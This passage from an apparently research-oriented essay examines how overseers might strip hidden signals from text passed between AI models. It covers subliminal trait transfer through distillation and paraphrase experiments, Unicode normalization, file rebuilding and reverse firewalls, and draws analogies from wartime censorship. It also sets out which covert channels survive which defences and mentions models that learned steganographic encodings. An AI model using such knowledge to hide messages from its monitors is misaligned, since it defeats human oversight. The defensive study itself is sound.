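*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the transfer is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, but that it can also occur between different models if the teacher answers a broad range of questions. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to the internal settings of both teacher and student. This made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's Llama, which suggests that the signal depends on arbitrary features of a model as well as on meaning.

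### Paraphrases that carry the rewriter's own traits

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a trait can pass through paraphrases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals. A teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, with instructions to love a particular animal, paraphrased them as faithfully as possible. A second model rejected paraphrases that strayed from the original meaning, and a filter removed words connected with the animal. The researchers then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

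For comparison, they trained another copy on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. They repeated the experiment for two animals using sentences hostile to them, such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the student named the animal as its favourite than the neutral teacher's student did.

| Teacher's favourite | Unrelated sentences | Hostile sentences |
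|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

The results for dolphins and eagles are clear. The owl result could be chance, and the wolf result is weak after allowing for the five comparisons. Hostile sentences made no consistent difference. A student trained on insults to dolphins that a dolphin-loving teacher had paraphrased named the dolphin about 52% of the time, compared with 34% for the neutral teacher's student.

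The paraphrases may still have carried a trace of the preference in their meaning. A second check rejected 1–2% of the accepted paraphrases, and no human readers verified the paraphrases. It is also unclear exactly what the student learned. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that experiments with teacher models that favour something cannot distinguish a preference for it from only a tendency to think of it.

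The rewriter was the source of the trait in this experiment, so the result shows that a rewriter can add its own traits even when every paraphrase is faithful. It does not show that a trait survives rewriting by a different model. The neutral teacher caused no significant change. Its student named dolphins 34.4% of the time, up from 31.8% before training, and eagles 13.5% of the time, down from 14.0%.

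### Whether a neutral rewriter would stop the transfer

To test paraphrasing as a barrier, researchers would need a biased teacher to write the text and a neutral model to paraphrase it before the student trained on it. Gisler and colleagues did not run this test. The closest result they mention is from Schrodi and colleagues (2025), who found that the transfer weakened when they reworded the student's task instructions to differ from the teacher's. They left the teacher's answers unchanged.

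A neutral paraphraser would probably help, because if the trait depends on a few divergence tokens, a rewriter that uses its own wording should replace many of them. But a light paraphraser that copies whole phrases would leave many in place, and it can't identify which ones matter.

Training also gives a weak signal many chances to have an effect. The 10,000 paraphrases in Gisler and colleagues' experiment contain roughly a megabyte of text, which is enough to hide about 3,000 bits at Roger and Greenblatt's rate. Specifying one of five animals takes only 2.3 bits. The comparison is rough because that rate is for deliberately hidden messages.

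A sequence of numbers cannot be paraphrased, because a rewriter could only copy it or replace it with different numbers. Computer code is only slightly easier to paraphrase. A preference for owls passed far more strongly through numbers than through paraphrased sentences, so the largest known effect occurs in data that can't be paraphrased.

A paraphraser from the same model family as the student could pass on its own traits, as GPT-4.1 nano did. A trusted model from a different family should be safer, although traits can sometimes transfer between families.

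Such an experiment could reuse much of Anthropic's retraining test, which trains one copy of a base model on a related model's own text and another on a paraphrase of that text. Anthropic compares only the two copies' maths scores. Asking both copies about preferences and behaviour that the related model acquired in training would show whether paraphrasing had reduced their transfer.

### Other ways to limit the transfer

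*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes two alternatives to rewriting. The first, inoculation prompting, requires developers to know what the trait is. They add the instruction that produced it to the student's training examples. The student can then associate the trait with the instruction, and should not show it when the instruction is absent. The second, consensus decoding, applies when several data sets cover the same task and only a minority carry the trait. It keeps the trait out of the output, but the student still learns it from any data set that contains it.

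Inspecting the text is unlikely to be enough, because the individual examples look harmless. Hadley and Gultepe propose instead examining how the data would change a model. In their experiments, the changes that training on biased data would produce lined up with the pattern they had used to bias the teacher. This could help developers recognise such data before using it.

Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each piece of training data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. The same precaution applies to a paraphraser, since its output becomes the training data.

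## Re-encoding, from fresh paper to cleaned files

Paraphrasing can change the facts in a text. Re-encoding avoids this risk when the hidden information is in the paper, the ink or the computer characters, because it can replace these without changing a word.

We can treat a message as a pair (c, k), where c is the content the addressee needs and k is every other feature of the object or file. Re-encoding keeps c and replaces k with k′. If the rewriter chooses k′ without reference to k, Bob can't recover anything Alice hid in k, whatever method she used. Anything she hid in c still reaches him, including a signal in her choice of words.

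Retyping a letter onto fresh paper meets this condition fairly well, but photographing it doesn't, because every mark in the photograph comes from a mark on the original. The photograph loses fine details but keeps coarse ones, so photographing gives a much weaker guarantee than retyping.

### Stamps, blank paper and envelopes

Wartime censors came closest to a full replacement with objects that had very little content. Kahn reports that American censorship stations kept a stock of postage stamps. Examiners removed stamps and substituted others of the same total value but a different number and denomination. Ten cents' worth of 1-, 2- and 5-cent stamps can come in ten combinations, which is enough for 3.3 bits, and the swap takes nearly all of that away. (Not quite all: if the new combination always differs from the old one, the addressee can rule out one of the ten, which is worth about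 0.15 bits.)

Americans also mailed blank writing paper to relatives in countries that were short of it. A blank sheet can hold a page of invisible writing, so, according to Kahn, the censors replaced it with their own paper. They didn't need chemical tests to do this, and the relatives lost nothing. If the censors matched the size and number of the sheets, only those could still carry a signal.

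Replacement doesn't work when the addressee wants a particular object. A stamp collector expecting a certain stamp doesn't want a different one of equal value. Snee (2022), in *Allied censorship of philatelic mail during World War II*, quotes a columnist who traced collectors' letters through the war. Special "philatelic censors" in the United States examined some of them, and British censors detained others. One envelope on the website *Censored and Military Postal History* (2004) passed through New York. It has postal marks from 1944, a censorship mark from June 1945, and a notice that the Office of Censorship had held it. According to the site, this was because it "probably contained stamps".

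Details on the outside of an envelope were easier to standardise. Linn's Stamp News describes a letter from Britain on which somebody, presumably a British censor, had blotted out the postmark and stuck a London label over the label of the town where the sender registered it. This was done to hide the place of posting from the Germans, who also censored the letter. If every letter left with a London label, senders also could not signal by choosing where to post.

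Handwritten letters were harder to reword than cables. American rules of February 1942 let censors paraphrase a cable, according to McDaniel's *The War on Words* (1972), but rewording a handwritten letter meant copying it all out. British censors sometimes left that to the writer. They used a 1944 form, IBCC Digital Archive's *Prisoner of war mail returned by censor*, to tell people writing to prisoners that they had to rewrite a letter the censor objected to, because deleting the offending words was not enough. The new letter was on clean paper, but the sender could put a signal back in, as with a cable returned for correction.

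### Secret ink and prepared paper

Since censors could not replace the paper under a handwritten letter, they mostly tested it for secret ink. Riverbank Laboratories' manual *The Production and Detection of Messages in Concealed Writing and Images* (1918) covers the look of the paper and ink before chemical tests. From July 1918 to the end of January 1919, American military intelligence examined an average of more than 2,000 letters a week in laboratories in New York and Washington. Smoot (2023), in *From the Ground Up*, reports that 50 of these examinations led to arrests, or about one letter in 1,200. Routine testing did not produce the best-known case, that of the German agent Maria de Victorica. Chemists developed her letters only after her arrest, and prosecutors then used them against her.

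In the Second World War, much of the effort to find hidden messages went into false alarms. Fruit juice, vinegar and milk work as invisible ink, and American boys in secret clubs used them to write to each other. McDaniel writes that censors could not tell these letters from a spy's, so the authorities had to investigate every one, and FBI agents had to explain the law to parents. Pierce (1945) concluded, in a memo on three years of spies' intercepted letters, that "many factors" besides chemical testing went into recognising them.

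Censors needed a different approach for prisoners of war, because the Geneva Convention gave prisoners the right to write home and severely limited the use of heat and chemicals on their letters. The United States held almost half a million prisoners, so it changed the paper before they wrote on it. The Government Printing Office's *The Secret History of Invisible Ink, Part 2* (2011) describes a coated paper called Sensicoat that turned green where moisture touched it, so a message written in lemon juice would be visible. Sensicoat was heavy and expensive, so the office's chemists followed it with a lighter paper called Analith.

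The Government Printing Office reports that secret messages fell greatly after that, but it gives no counts and is describing its own achievement. The response of German intelligence is better evidence. From mid-1944, censors found small lumps of putty-like "dry ink" in parcels for prisoners, which suggests that liquid inks had become too risky. The chemists then developed a third paper that also reacted to dry inks. By 1945 the government had ordered more than 29 million sheets at $1.04 per thousand, about $30,000 in all.

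### Photographed letters

The largest re-encoding operation of the war was meant to save cargo space. Under the American V-mail system, letters to and from the armed forces travelled overseas as microfilm, and a station near the addressee printed each one as a small photograph. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Before Email There Was V-Mail*, the system carried more than 550 million pieces between June 1942 and April 1945. A museum curator told the magazine that the copy lost things like perfume and drops of ink, which is one reason people still preferred ordinary letters even though V-mail was faster.

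We Are The Mighty's *Here's How WWII's V-Mail Prevented Espionage* adds that the copies did not carry invisible ink, microdots (photographs shrunk to the size of a full stop) or tiny writing, because the print was a quarter of the original size. The claim is plausible, but the article cites no test of it. V-mail also served soldiers and their families, who were not the main worry of censors looking for spies.

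The handwriting survived, and it could carry signals. A 1939 British censorship manual, discussed on ScienceBlogs, warned examiners about odd breaks inside handwritten words and about marks hidden in a fashion drawing and a map. Typing out the letter would remove the breaks, but a photograph would keep any large enough to see.

The map shows how unpredictable this kind of copying is. Readers of the blog tried to find the map's message in a scan. One complained that the pencil marks and the printed streets had come out in the same colour, which may have destroyed part of the evidence. Although the scan had damaged the signal, readers still recovered the words "alles fertig" ("everything is ready").

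### Look-alike and invisible characters

Like paper and ink, computer text can carry information that readers do not see. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, contains many characters that look identical or are invisible. A page of 1,000 characters has about 170 spaces. If each space could be one of two kinds that look alike, the page could carry about 170 hidden bits, more than fifty times what Roger and Greenblatt's best methods got through a paraphraser.

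Unicode normalization replaces certain variants of a character with a standard one. Two of its forms are NFC, which merges different ways of storing the same character, and NFKC, which also merges characters that differ mainly in appearance.

| Difference between two texts | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| é as one character, or as e plus an accent | Gone | Gone |
| Ordinary or non-breaking space | Remains | Gone |
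| Ordinary or full-width letters | Remains | Gone |
| 5 or superscript ⁵ | Remains | Gone |
| Latin a or Cyrillic а | Remains | Remains |
| Zero-width space present or absent | Remains | Remains |

Normalization is full canonicalization for the differences it covers. The last two rows are gaps for an overseer but not mistakes in the standard. Latin and Cyrillic are different alphabets, and a program that merged them would misspell Russian.

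NFKC can also introduce serious errors, such as turning 2⁵ into 25 in a maths solution. A stricter operation, meant for comparing names and identifiers, also deletes most invisible characters, but it puts everything into lower case. The Unicode Consortium publishes a table of look-alike characters that helps software spot fake web addresses, but it is unsuitable for cleaning prose because it converts "m" into "rn" so that the two match.

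An overseer who expects only English can follow a simpler rule and keep only the 95 characters on a standard American keyboard, converting known variants to them and rejecting or deleting anything else. Look-alike characters can then no longer carry a hidden message. The rule would also strip accents from names, remove most mathematical symbols and make other languages unreadable. Even invisible characters have legitimate uses, since Persian spelling needs one of them and another joins several emoji into a single picture. Which details are unneeded therefore depends on the language.

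Models do use this layer under some conditions. A good character map would have reversed the look-alike characters that Skaf and colleagues' model learned to use, but not the synonyms it also used. It also would not have removed the numbers that Karpov's models hid in initial letters, because those letters are part of the words.

### Layout, metadata and rebuilt documents

A program can also standardize formatting by capitalizing every heading the same way, using one style of list, reducing repeated spaces to one and breaking lines by a fixed rule. Anwar and colleagues did not test this in their loan experiment, but capitalizing all headings the same way would have completely removed the signal in the capitals, because both versions of a heading would have come out the same. It would also have avoided the damage that aggressive paraphrasing caused.

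A fixed layout causes its own problems when the layout carries meaning. Numbered steps can refer to each other ("repeat step 3"), indentation is part of the grammar of the programming language Python, and a poem needs its line breaks. A layout rule that is safe for loan summaries could break a program.

Files also contain metadata, information about the file such as its author, the time of the last edit or the camera that took a picture. A deleted metadata field can't carry a hidden message, but a program can delete only the fields it was written to find. Modern document formats have so many optional parts that any list of parts to remove will probably miss some.

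Rebuilding reverses the approach. A program extracts only the content it recognises, such as paragraphs, tables and pictures, and writes a new file around it. The new file's structure meets the condition for a fresh copy because it comes from the program. Signals in the words and pictures pass through, and so can a signal in the order of the parts. Users lose whatever the program does not rebuild, which may include comments, spreadsheet formulas and the record of edits.

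Organisations already re-encode files to keep out malicious software. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has published a pattern for importing data safely. A program first converts the untrusted file into a simpler format. The data then crosses a break in the network connection, and a separate program on the other side checks that it has the expected form. The check is necessary because a malicious file could take over the converter. An overseer of AI systems has a similar problem if the sender of a message can manipulate the model that rewrites it.

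Deep Secure's *Government Safely Uploading Data* (2020) describes a public body that wanted people to upload documents and images through its website but feared that the site would become a "backdoor" for malware. It bought Deep Secure's service, which rebuilds each file. Deep Secure claims that the rebuilt files are "100% malware-free". This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and even if it is true, the files could still carry hidden messages, because a message needs only a difference that the recipient can read, while malware usually needs its code to arrive intact and run.

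Official advice does not always call for rebuilding data. For manual imports, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends scanning data for malicious and active content and quarantining whatever fails, an approach that relies on detection. The NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) warns against treating protection between networks as a single device that eliminates risk, and recommends working out what each data flow is for and what could go wrong with it.

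### Re-saving images and sound

A rebuilt document still contains its original pictures, and a picture can hold far more hidden data than a page of text. The usual defense is to save each picture again with some loss of detail. JPEG, the common format for photographs, divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the strength of each pattern. MP3 does something similar with sound and discards much of what louder sounds would drown out.

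A simpler kind of rounding shows how this removes hidden data. Suppose each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255, which takes 8 bits, and a program rounds every value down to a multiple of 8. Only 32 levels remain, which take 5 bits. The rounding erases the other 3 bits and anything hidden in them, and most people would notice little difference in a detailed photograph.

The remaining 5 bits describe the picture itself. A sender who changes those has to shift the brightness by at least a full step, which might be visible in a clear sky but not in gravel. Rounding is only guaranteed to remove the smallest differences, so designers of image watermarks use larger ones when they want a mark to survive re-saving. Even a low rate of surviving bits can be enough for a message, because photographs are so large. One bit per thousand pixels gives 12,000 bits in a 12-megapixel picture.

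Large covers can sometimes favour the warden instead. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, studied channels in which the sender and receiver have no secret key, as when they are still trying to agree on one. They found that the number of errors needed to derail such a channel grows no faster than the square root of the size of the cover. If 100 errors are enough in an image with 10,000 usable places, then about 1,000 are enough in an image with a million, so the share of places the warden has to damage falls from 1% to 0.1%. The result does not apply to Alice and Bob in Simmons's story, who share a key, but it might apply to two AI models with no prearranged code.

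Some images allow a much stronger treatment. If a model has drawn a bar chart, a program can redraw it from its numbers in a standard style. This removes any signal hidden in the colours, fonts or individual pixels, so only the numbers can still hold one. A photograph of a street can't be redrawn this way, because nobody can list everything in it that a viewer might need.

### How much a warden can change

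Under Fisk and colleagues' rule of minimal requisite fidelity, a warden alters everything up to the point where a legitimate user would notice. On a computer network, the warden can often work out that point exactly. For example, each packet of data in an ordinary internet connection has a 16-bit field called the urgent pointer, which the receiving computer ignores unless a separate flag is on. A warden can set the field to zero in every packet where the flag is off, which removes 16 possible hidden bits without affecting legitimate users.

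Resetting other fields disrupts legitimate uses. One such field is an 8-bit counter in every packet, which each router lowers by one so that lost packets do not circulate forever. A warden at the edge of a network can give all outgoing packets the same starting value, and web pages and email will still arrive. But engineers use the counter to trace packets' routes, and their tools would stop working properly. Whether that is acceptable depends on who the legitimate users are.

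The same reasoning explains why Fisk and colleagues could aim for a warden that ran at high speed without supervision. Their Los Alamos National Laboratory project on active wardens targeted "extraneous or ambiguous information", and they expected that removing it would also stop some attacks unrelated to hidden messages. For example, an attacker can sometimes get past a security program by sending data that the program and the target computer interpret differently. Putting packets in standard form prevents this by leaving only one interpretation.

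A sender can test methods against a fixed set of rules, as the German switch to dry ink showed. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) proposes a warden that keeps changing its rules to counter covert channels that automatically adjust until they get past the filters. A method the sender has found may then soon stop working. This helps when the warden cannot apply every rule at once, but it adds nothing for a field that the warden already sets to a constant, because the sender cannot hide anything there.

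### Messages that a firewall can safely randomize

For some cryptographic messages, a rewriter can provably remove the hidden information. In *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (2015), Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz asked how Alice could stay safe if her own computer might be compromised. They were prompted by Edward Snowden's revelations that American intelligence had tampered with computer hardware on its way to customers.

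Encryption is an ideal place for such a computer to hide messages. Most modern methods use a fresh random number for each message, so encrypting the same text twice gives different results. Nobody can tell whether the number was really random, so a corrupt program can choose one that leaks a secret to an eavesdropper.

ElGamal encryption, a standard method, shows how a firewall can prevent this. Bob publishes two numbers, g and h = gˣ, and keeps x secret. To encrypt a message m, Alice's computer picks a random number r and sends the pair

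(gʳ, m·hʳ).

Bob raises the first part to the power x, which gives him hʳ, and divides the second part by it to get m. The firewall stands between them. It picks its own random number s and multiplies the two parts by gˢ and hˢ, so Bob receives

(gʳ⁺ˢ, m·hʳ⁺ˢ).

He decrypts this in the usual way and gets the same m. The exponents start again after a fixed number, like the hours on a clock. If someone moves the hand forward by a completely random number of hours, no one can tell from its final position where it began. In the same way, r + s is equally likely to take any value, whatever r the corrupt computer chose. An eavesdropper who knows the computer's code still learns nothing from the pair, as long as a standard problem in cryptography is as hard as experts believe.

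The firewall does this without knowing m, r or Bob's secret. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz require that Alice not have to trust it any more than the wire that carries the message. They set three conditions: an honest computer's messages must still work, the protocol must stay secure whatever a corrupt computer does, and a corrupt computer must not be able to leak anything through the firewall. Alice can also put several firewalls in a row, and she is protected if at least one works correctly. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz proved that any protocol can be converted into one that does the same job and has a firewall that stops leaks to eavesdroppers.

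The proof doesn't prevent a corrupt computer from sending Bob information through the content of m, since he still receives m. This is the cryptographic counterpart of a meaning signal. Much of the research also assumes a fairly well-behaved attacker. Chakraborty, Dziembowski and Nielsen note in *Reverse Firewalls for Actively Secure MPCs* that it usually assumes the tampered device still carries out the protocol's normal function.

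Prose has nothing that corresponds to s. In ElGamal, the encrypted versions of m form an exactly defined set, and one multiplication picks a member at random, with no trace of the one Alice's computer sent. Nobody can list all the sentences that mean the same as a given one, and people would disagree about which ones belong. A paraphraser also has to read the original, so its choices tend to depend on the wording it was supposed to erase. Users have to trust it far more than a reverse firewall, since it can get a fact wrong or, as Gisler and colleagues found, add traits of its own. Several paraphrasers in a row give no guarantee comparable to that of several firewalls, and each one may introduce new errors.

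Cryptographers have a second solution that needs no firewall. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz report that Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway had earlier recommended encryption methods that leave the sender no random choice. With a shared key and a running count of messages, each text has only one valid encrypted form, so if a computer sends anything else, it can be detected. Applied to ordinary language, this would mean allowing only one wording for each permitted message.

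## Wartime bans and fixed-text messages

If a sender can only pick phrases from a fixed list, each message has one possible wording, so the sender can't hide a signal in the choice of words. Britain gave its soldiers such a service in each world war. Censors also used a cruder method, banning whole kinds of messages that they could neither check nor safely reword.

### Chess games, crosswords and knitting patterns

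Chess players in different countries used to play by post, sending one move at a time. American censors stopped these games in the Second World War. Byron Price, who directed the Office of Censorship, explained in a November 1945 report that "the symbols might or might not be entirely innocent" (quoted in flyingpenguin's *Censorship is essential in wartime, and we are at war*).

In the middle of a chess game, a player often has about 30 legal moves. If four of them are sensible, the choice among them can carry 2 bits of a hidden message, and 40 such choices can carry 80 bits. A censor who plays well can spot an absurd move, but he can't tell why the player preferred one sensible move to another. He also can't remove the signal by writing the move in a different notation, and if he substitutes another move, he ruins the game.

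Kahn's history says censors also worried about crosswords, knitting instructions and cabled flower orders. In one of his stories, the censors held a letter until an examiner had knitted the sweater it described. This was a weak test because many patterns make a wearable sweater, and the sender could have chosen one whose stitches encoded a message. Someone ordering flowers can likewise choose the flower, the number and the day, and every choice looks natural.

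Censorship rules for occupied Germany, printed in 1947, banned crosswords, chess problems and other games, as well as music manuscripts, shorthand and Braille. An examiner who can't read shorthand or Braille can pass the letter to someone who can turn it into ordinary prose. An expert is much less help with a chess problem, because they can solve it and still not know why the sender chose it.

In June 1942 the American censors also stopped people from mailing confirmation copies of telegrams and telephone messages abroad. According to the Evening Post's *U.S. Censorship* (1942), they feared that someone might pass information to the enemy in what looked like a routine confirmation. Though the notice doesn't mention it, the ban also prevented mailed copies from showing addressees the original wording of telegrams that censors had reworded.

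### Song requests and open microphones

Enemy agents and submarines could listen to American radio, but the government let stations censor themselves under a voluntary code. VCU Libraries' *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* summarises the June 1942 edition, which kept telephone calls off the air because stations could not vet them. The Office of Censorship's *Code of Wartime Practices For American Broadcasters* (1943), a revision dated 1 December, has more detailed rules.

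It asked stations to refuse any song request that came by telephone, by telegraph or in person. They could play a written request if they held it for an unspecified time, staggered the order of the requests and rewrote any text they read out. The irregular delay that Kahn describes was one of these three measures. Delay disrupted signals in the timing, staggering those in the order, and rewriting those in the wording of a dedication, but the choice of song could still carry a signal.

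Stations could broadcast an anniversary greeting, but not on the anniversary itself or at the time the listener had asked for. They also had to refuse telephoned announcements about lost pets, club meetings and goods to swap. They could make an exception for emergencies, such as an appeal for blood donors, once they had confirmed who was asking.

Nobody can reword a live remark after it airs, so the code asked stations to drop interviews in the street, at airports and in train terminals. It treated informal interviews in groups of 10 to 25 people as the greatest danger, because an enemy agent could most easily get to the microphone there. In studio quizzes with fewer than 50 people in the audience, stations had to choose contestants in a way that guaranteed nobody a place. If a station draws three contestants at random from 50 people, an agent has a 6% chance of being one of them, so he can't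 promise a listener a message on a particular night.

The rules for foreign-language programmes were stricter. Speakers had to submit a complete script, and a linguist checked the broadcast against the script as it aired. Speakers could not depart from the script, so any signal had to be in the text the station had already read.

### Private codes and published code books

Telegraph companies charged by the word, so businesses used code books in which one word stood for a whole phrase. In an 1896 book for travellers, GULLIBLE meant "Baggage seized by the Customs". Bellovin explains in *Compression, Correction, Confidentiality, and Comprehension* that such codes began as a way to save money, when twenty words across the Atlantic cost $100. The Acme code of 1923 had 100,000 five-letter code words, so each could carry log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits of open content.

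A censor who had the codebook could decode a cable and then treat it like any other, but he had no codebook for a code that two correspondents had devised themselves. The American Director of Naval Communications' *Cable Censorship Regulations* (1917) therefore prohibited private codes and cables that were "obscure and not understandable to the censor". A US Navy memorandum from 1944, reproduced by Goat Locker, still told sailors not to use private codes in their letters.

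In September 1939, French censors told the American embassy that they would not deliver or forward any cable they couldn't decipher, according to *The Ambassador in France (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State*. Senders could use plain English or French, or one of eight listed codes. The censors were willing to add one or two common American codes if they received complete keys.

Britain at first banned all codes in overseas telegrams. On 11 October 1939, a minister told Parliament that the government was considering whether to permit certain codes under safeguards (Hansard, 1939). A route to New Zealand may already have been exempt, because a New Zealand notice allowed four published codes in cables to the United Kingdom from 2 October (reproduced in Papers Past, *Cables in Code*).

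The lists of permitted codes then grew, but they differed by destination. From January 1940, according to a notice in Papers Past, New Zealanders could use the four codes in cables to most of the Empire. South Africa allowed only two of them, and the Anglo-Egyptian Sudan allowed none. Outside the Empire, Argentina, Chile and Egypt were among the countries that allowed no codes. The Wairarapa Times-Age (1942) later listed nine codes for cables to the United States.

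The restriction made cables readable but barely reduced what a sender could say. A merchant could still choose between two phrases with nearly the same meaning, or write part of a cable in code and part in plain words. Bellovin also describes users who added secrecy to a known codebook by shifting every entry by an agreed number. A censor who looked up the words in such a cable would usually get nonsense, and could stop it as obscure.

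### The Field Service Post Card

In the First World War, the British Army gave soldiers a card, Army Form A 2042, printed with sentences about their health and mail. Soldiers crossed out the sentences that did not apply and added only the date and their signature. If a soldier wrote anything else, the Army would destroy the card. The Postal Museum explains that the card could pass without censorship, which saved the time needed to read a letter. Soldiers could send two cards a week, and 677,450 cards reached Britain in one week of 1916.

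The Dominion's *Messages from the Front* (October 1914) printed the official text. The Stratford Evening Post's *I Am Well* (September 1914) printed a slightly different version. The table gives the number of combinations that make sense.

| Subject | What a soldier could report | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Nothing; quite well; or in hospital, sick or wounded, with either, both or neither of two hopeful remarks | 10 |
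| Movement | Going down to the base, or nothing | 2 |
| Mail received | Any of a letter, a telegram and a parcel; if no letter, a possible complaint about none "lately" or "for a long time" | 16 |
| Next letter | A letter will follow, or nothing | 2 |

There are eight hospital reports, because a soldier could be sick or wounded and could add neither remark, either one, or both. There are 16 mail reports. Four combinations of mail include a letter, which rules out a complaint, and the other four each allow three options, giving 4 + (4 × 3) = 16.

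There are 10 × 2 × 16 × 2 = 640 possible cards, including one with every sentence struck out. By the log₂ rule, a card can carry at most 9.3 bits. This limit covers the open and hidden messages together, so a soldier who reported everything truthfully had no freedom left in choosing sentences. But a soldier willing to mislead his family about a parcel could use his report of it as a signal, because nobody checked whether it had arrived.

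The count also depends on soldiers keeping the sentences whole, which they did not always do. On a card in the Postal Museum, James Hendry struck out words so that pieces of several printed sentences joined to say he was well and hoped to stay so "for a long time". The Army had printed that last phrase for complaints about missing letters. The sentences in the 1914 text have about 55 words, so if a soldier could strike out each word separately, and nonsense were allowed, the limit would rise from 9.3 to about 55 bits.

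Other exceptions left a little more room for hidden messages. At Christmas the Army let soldiers add two optional phrases in their own handwriting, "A Merry Christmas" and "A Happy New Year". A version of the card that Gloucestershire County Council reproduces has blanks for the dates of letters and telegrams. If a soldier could plausibly enter any of 14 days, one such blank could carry another 3.8 bits.

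### Wilfred Owen's double line

The rules specified what a soldier could add, but not how he should strike out a sentence. According to Ransom Center Magazine's *Postcards from France* (2012), the English poet Wilfred Owen, who served as an officer in France, agreed with his mother that if he was advancing to the front line, he would send a card with "I am being sent down to base" struck out twice. She could not have learned this from a single line, because any soldier who was not going to the base would have struck out that sentence.

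The magazine shows a card from 5 April 1917 with the double line, sent a few days before Owen moved to an area of heavy fighting. The card is evidence for the agreement, but the magazine cites no document that records it, and Owen may have struck out the sentence twice without meaning anything by it. The Harry Ransom Center in Texas holds more than a dozen of his cards. Comparing them with his movements would be a good test, since the double line should appear when he was going to the front and not otherwise.

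The magazine also quotes a letter of 29 October 1918, in which Owen told his mother he didn't want to send field cards "in case you suppose they mean in the Line". This confirms she might take a card as news of his position. But the letter refers to the card itself, not to how he marked it, so perhaps sending any field card instead of a letter signalled that he was at the front.

The catalogue entry for First World War Poetry Digital Archive's *Letter To Susan Owen* (2024) describes another letter, in which Owen used a prearranged code to tell his mother where he was. This makes the story about the cards more believable, but the magazine is careless with dates. It says that the Army issued the card in November 1914, although a New Zealand newspaper had printed it two months earlier. It also says that Owen died nine days after the October letter, when he died six days after it. Some agreement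 about the cards seems likely, but the double line is less certain.

If the story is true, Owen's signal carried one bit, but the same method could have carried more. Emory University's *Field Service Post Card* describes a card on which the sender struck out everything except that he was quite well and that a letter would follow. He struck out at least four sentences, and choosing between one line and two for each would have carried at least 4 bits. Other soldiers circled sentences instead, as on a card that Ptak (2015) describes, so the marks varied among honest senders too.

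Re-encoding would have removed all of these signals. A clerk could have read which sentences Owen had kept and struck out the others on a fresh card with one ruled line each. His mother would then have received the same card whether he had used one line or two.

At half a minute per card, copying the cards from that one week of 1916 would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly 120 clerks working 48 hours each. Families would also have lost the handwritten signature, which showed that the soldier had been alive to sign it. If the signal was the choice between a card and a letter, copying the card would not have affected it, and the Army would have had to take away that choice as well.

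### Expeditionary Force Messages

In the Second World War, the British Post Office offered cheap telegrams to and from the forces overseas, called Expeditionary Force Messages (EFMs). *EFM Telegram 1941* (Dobbs, 2021) traces their history through Post Office circulars. When the service began in February 1940, senders could word their messages largely as they liked, in plain English and subject to censorship. From 16 June 1941 they had to choose from a list of numbered phrases, for a fixed fee of two shillings and sixpence. India continued to let senders write their own wording until May 1943.

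The change may have had more to do with message traffic than with spies. About 20,000 messages had piled up by January 1941, and a number takes less time to send than a sentence. Fixed phrases also kept out news that a censor might miss. A collector who replied to Dobbs owns a telegram, sent from Aden in September 1940, that mentions an officer killed in an Italian air raid. He was surprised that the censor had passed it. A sender limited to the standard phrases could not have named the officer in the text.

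Time's *World War Numbers for Love* gives examples from the launch: in a message to a soldier, 61 stood for "You are more than ever in my thoughts" and 32 for "All my love dearest". The telegraph carried only the numbers, and an office at the other end wrote out the phrases. This routinely re-encoded every message, so a double stroke like Owen's would never have reached the addressee.

In August 1944 the War Secretary told Parliament that a sender could choose three phrases from a list of 189 (Hansard, 1944). If the phrases must all be different, there are 189 × 188 × 187 = 6,644,484 ways to send three in order. Adding the messages with only one or two phrases brings the total to 6,680,205, or 22.7 bits.

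Some of that capacity came from the order of the phrases, which often didn't matter. For example, a wife could put the phrase about her love before or after the one about her thoughts. If the telegraph office had always sent the phrase numbers from lowest to highest, there would have been 1,125,369 different messages, or 20.1 bits, which is about 2.6 bits less. Sorting wouldn't have changed any of the phrases, though it might have put some in an odd order.

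| Message | Permitted texts | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| EFM, three phrases in any order | 6,680,205 | 22.7 bits |
| EFM, with the numbers sorted | 1,125,369 | 20.1 bits |
| Field Service Post Card, sensible combinations | 640 | 9.3 bits |
| EFM at Christmas 1942 | 6 | 2.6 bits |

The last row comes from a temporary rule. Christmas traffic in 1941 had overloaded the cables, so from 7 to 27 December 1942 the Post Office allowed each sender only one of six greetings, identified by the letters A to F. Five of the six ended with "All well", so a family with bad news had to choose the other one or say something false.

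Shortening the list a little would not have helped much. The American version of the service, which began four months after Pearl Harbor, had about 150 phrases, according to Time. That is a fifth fewer than the British list of 1944, but it reduces the capacity by only 1 bit, to 21.7 bits. The list would have had to be cut to nine phrases to match the capacity of the postcard with three phrases in any order.

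The numbers also don't cover the whole telegram. In *Time*'s examples, one sender signs "yours ever, Gladys" and another "love, Jacqueline", so senders could apparently still choose their closing words. A choice among four natural sign-offs adds 2 bits. The War Secretary said soldiers in the Mediterranean could send as many EFMs as they liked. Six EFMs at 22.7 bits each could carry a 128-bit key for fifteen shillings, although a family that exchanged six strange combinations in a week might attract attention.

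These totals count every combination, including "Son born" and "Daughter born" in the same telegram from people who had no children. A sender limited to believable news could use far fewer. But the list included "Son born", which is almost the same phrase the Army's cryptography manual gave as an example of a code for departing ships. Fixed wording prevented the sender from choosing between "son" and "boy", but the phrase could still have a secret meaning.

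### What the restrictions cost

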